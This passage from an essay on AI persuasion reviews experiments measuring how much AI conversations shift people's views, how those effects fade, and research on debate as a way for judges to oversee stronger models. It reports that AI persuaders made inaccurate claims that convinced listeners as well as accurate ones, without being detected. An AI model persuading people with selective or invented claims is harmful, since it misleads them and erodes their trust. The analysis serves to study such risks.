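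If people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, they are ignoring how the claims were selected. Thirty-seven claims in favour of a policy are weak evidence that the policy is good if the AI could have found as many against it.

### How far this is from convincing anyone of anything

The AI in these experiments moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Agreement isn't a credence, but a listener whose credence rose by the same amount, from 50% to 63%, would multiply her odds by 1.7. The library's reader multiplied his by 9,801 when he went from 1% to 99%. Matching that would take more than 17 such conversations in a row, even if each had its full effect and none of it faded.

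Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effects.

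The figures are more impressive for people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. Some would presumably have given a different answer the second time anyway, but much smaller shifts could decide a close election.

The experiments also didn't test whether the AI could argue equally well for anything. They used only one side of each proposal, which the debaters had picked because they thought it would be easiest to argue. Participants may have been right to shift their views if they had never heard a good case for those proposals before. The coin-toss test would require assigning the AI each side of the same question equally often. If it shifted people's views by 13 points in either direction, listeners would be discounting its arguments far too little.

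Hackenburg and colleagues report that labeling messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive. Such a label identifies the author, but not what the author wanted or left out. Information about motives reduced advisers' influence in Schoar and Sun's experiment, but didn't stop advisers from influencing investors in Barron and Fries's.

A more direct test of the library puzzle would ask listeners to forecast how far an argument will move them, then compare the forecasts with the results. Brenner and colleagues did something similar for confidence, asking people who had read one side whether they would be more or less confident in their prediction if they had read both. Sixty per cent expected to be more confident, and only 25% less. In the earlier experiments, people who had read both sides were less confident. If listeners are equally poor at forecasting how far they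 will be persuaded, an arguer could often exceed their expectations without having to predict what those expectations are.

### Whether true conclusions get better arguments

How much a listener can learn from a convincing argument depends on whether even a very intelligent AI can argue more easily for something true than for something false. The library story's author believed that it can.

In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners also couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate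 ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

A selective arguer loses one of his limits when false claims persuade people as well as true ones. The honest seller of the diamond box eventually runs out of signs to mention, but a dishonest seller can always invent more. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so for now, whether this limit applies to AI models depends largely on how developers train and instruct them.

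But a false claim can support a true conclusion, and a policy proposal isn't simply true or false. To measure the advantage of arguing for a true conclusion, researchers need questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues used such questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. Two AI models that had read the story each argued for one of the answers. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after the debate, compared with 60% without arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

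If human judges are right 88% of the time, a judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or 7.3, in favour of the answer she chose. Without the debate, the ratio would be 1.5. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, so in this setting extra skill helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than it helped the opponent.

A single arguer assigned an answer to defend is less useful to a judge than a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. AI judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy on every kind of task tested. When the arguers could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers also convinced judges less often in debates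 than in consultancy.

Compared with answering the question without any arguments, hearing a debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but gave mixed results when the judge already had the same information. This fits the theory that opposing arguers help a listener more by revealing facts than by offering rival interpretations of facts she already has. The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for debates between much more capable arguers.

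Brenner and colleagues' students benefited less from hearing a second side. Those who read both sides made smaller errors than those who read only the plaintiff's arguments, but did no better than those who read only the defendant's. The lawyers' arguments added no facts to the background, so students learned nothing new from the second side, though reading it made them less sure of their predictions. The single question about the strength of the missing side removed more than half of the bias in students who had not read that side.
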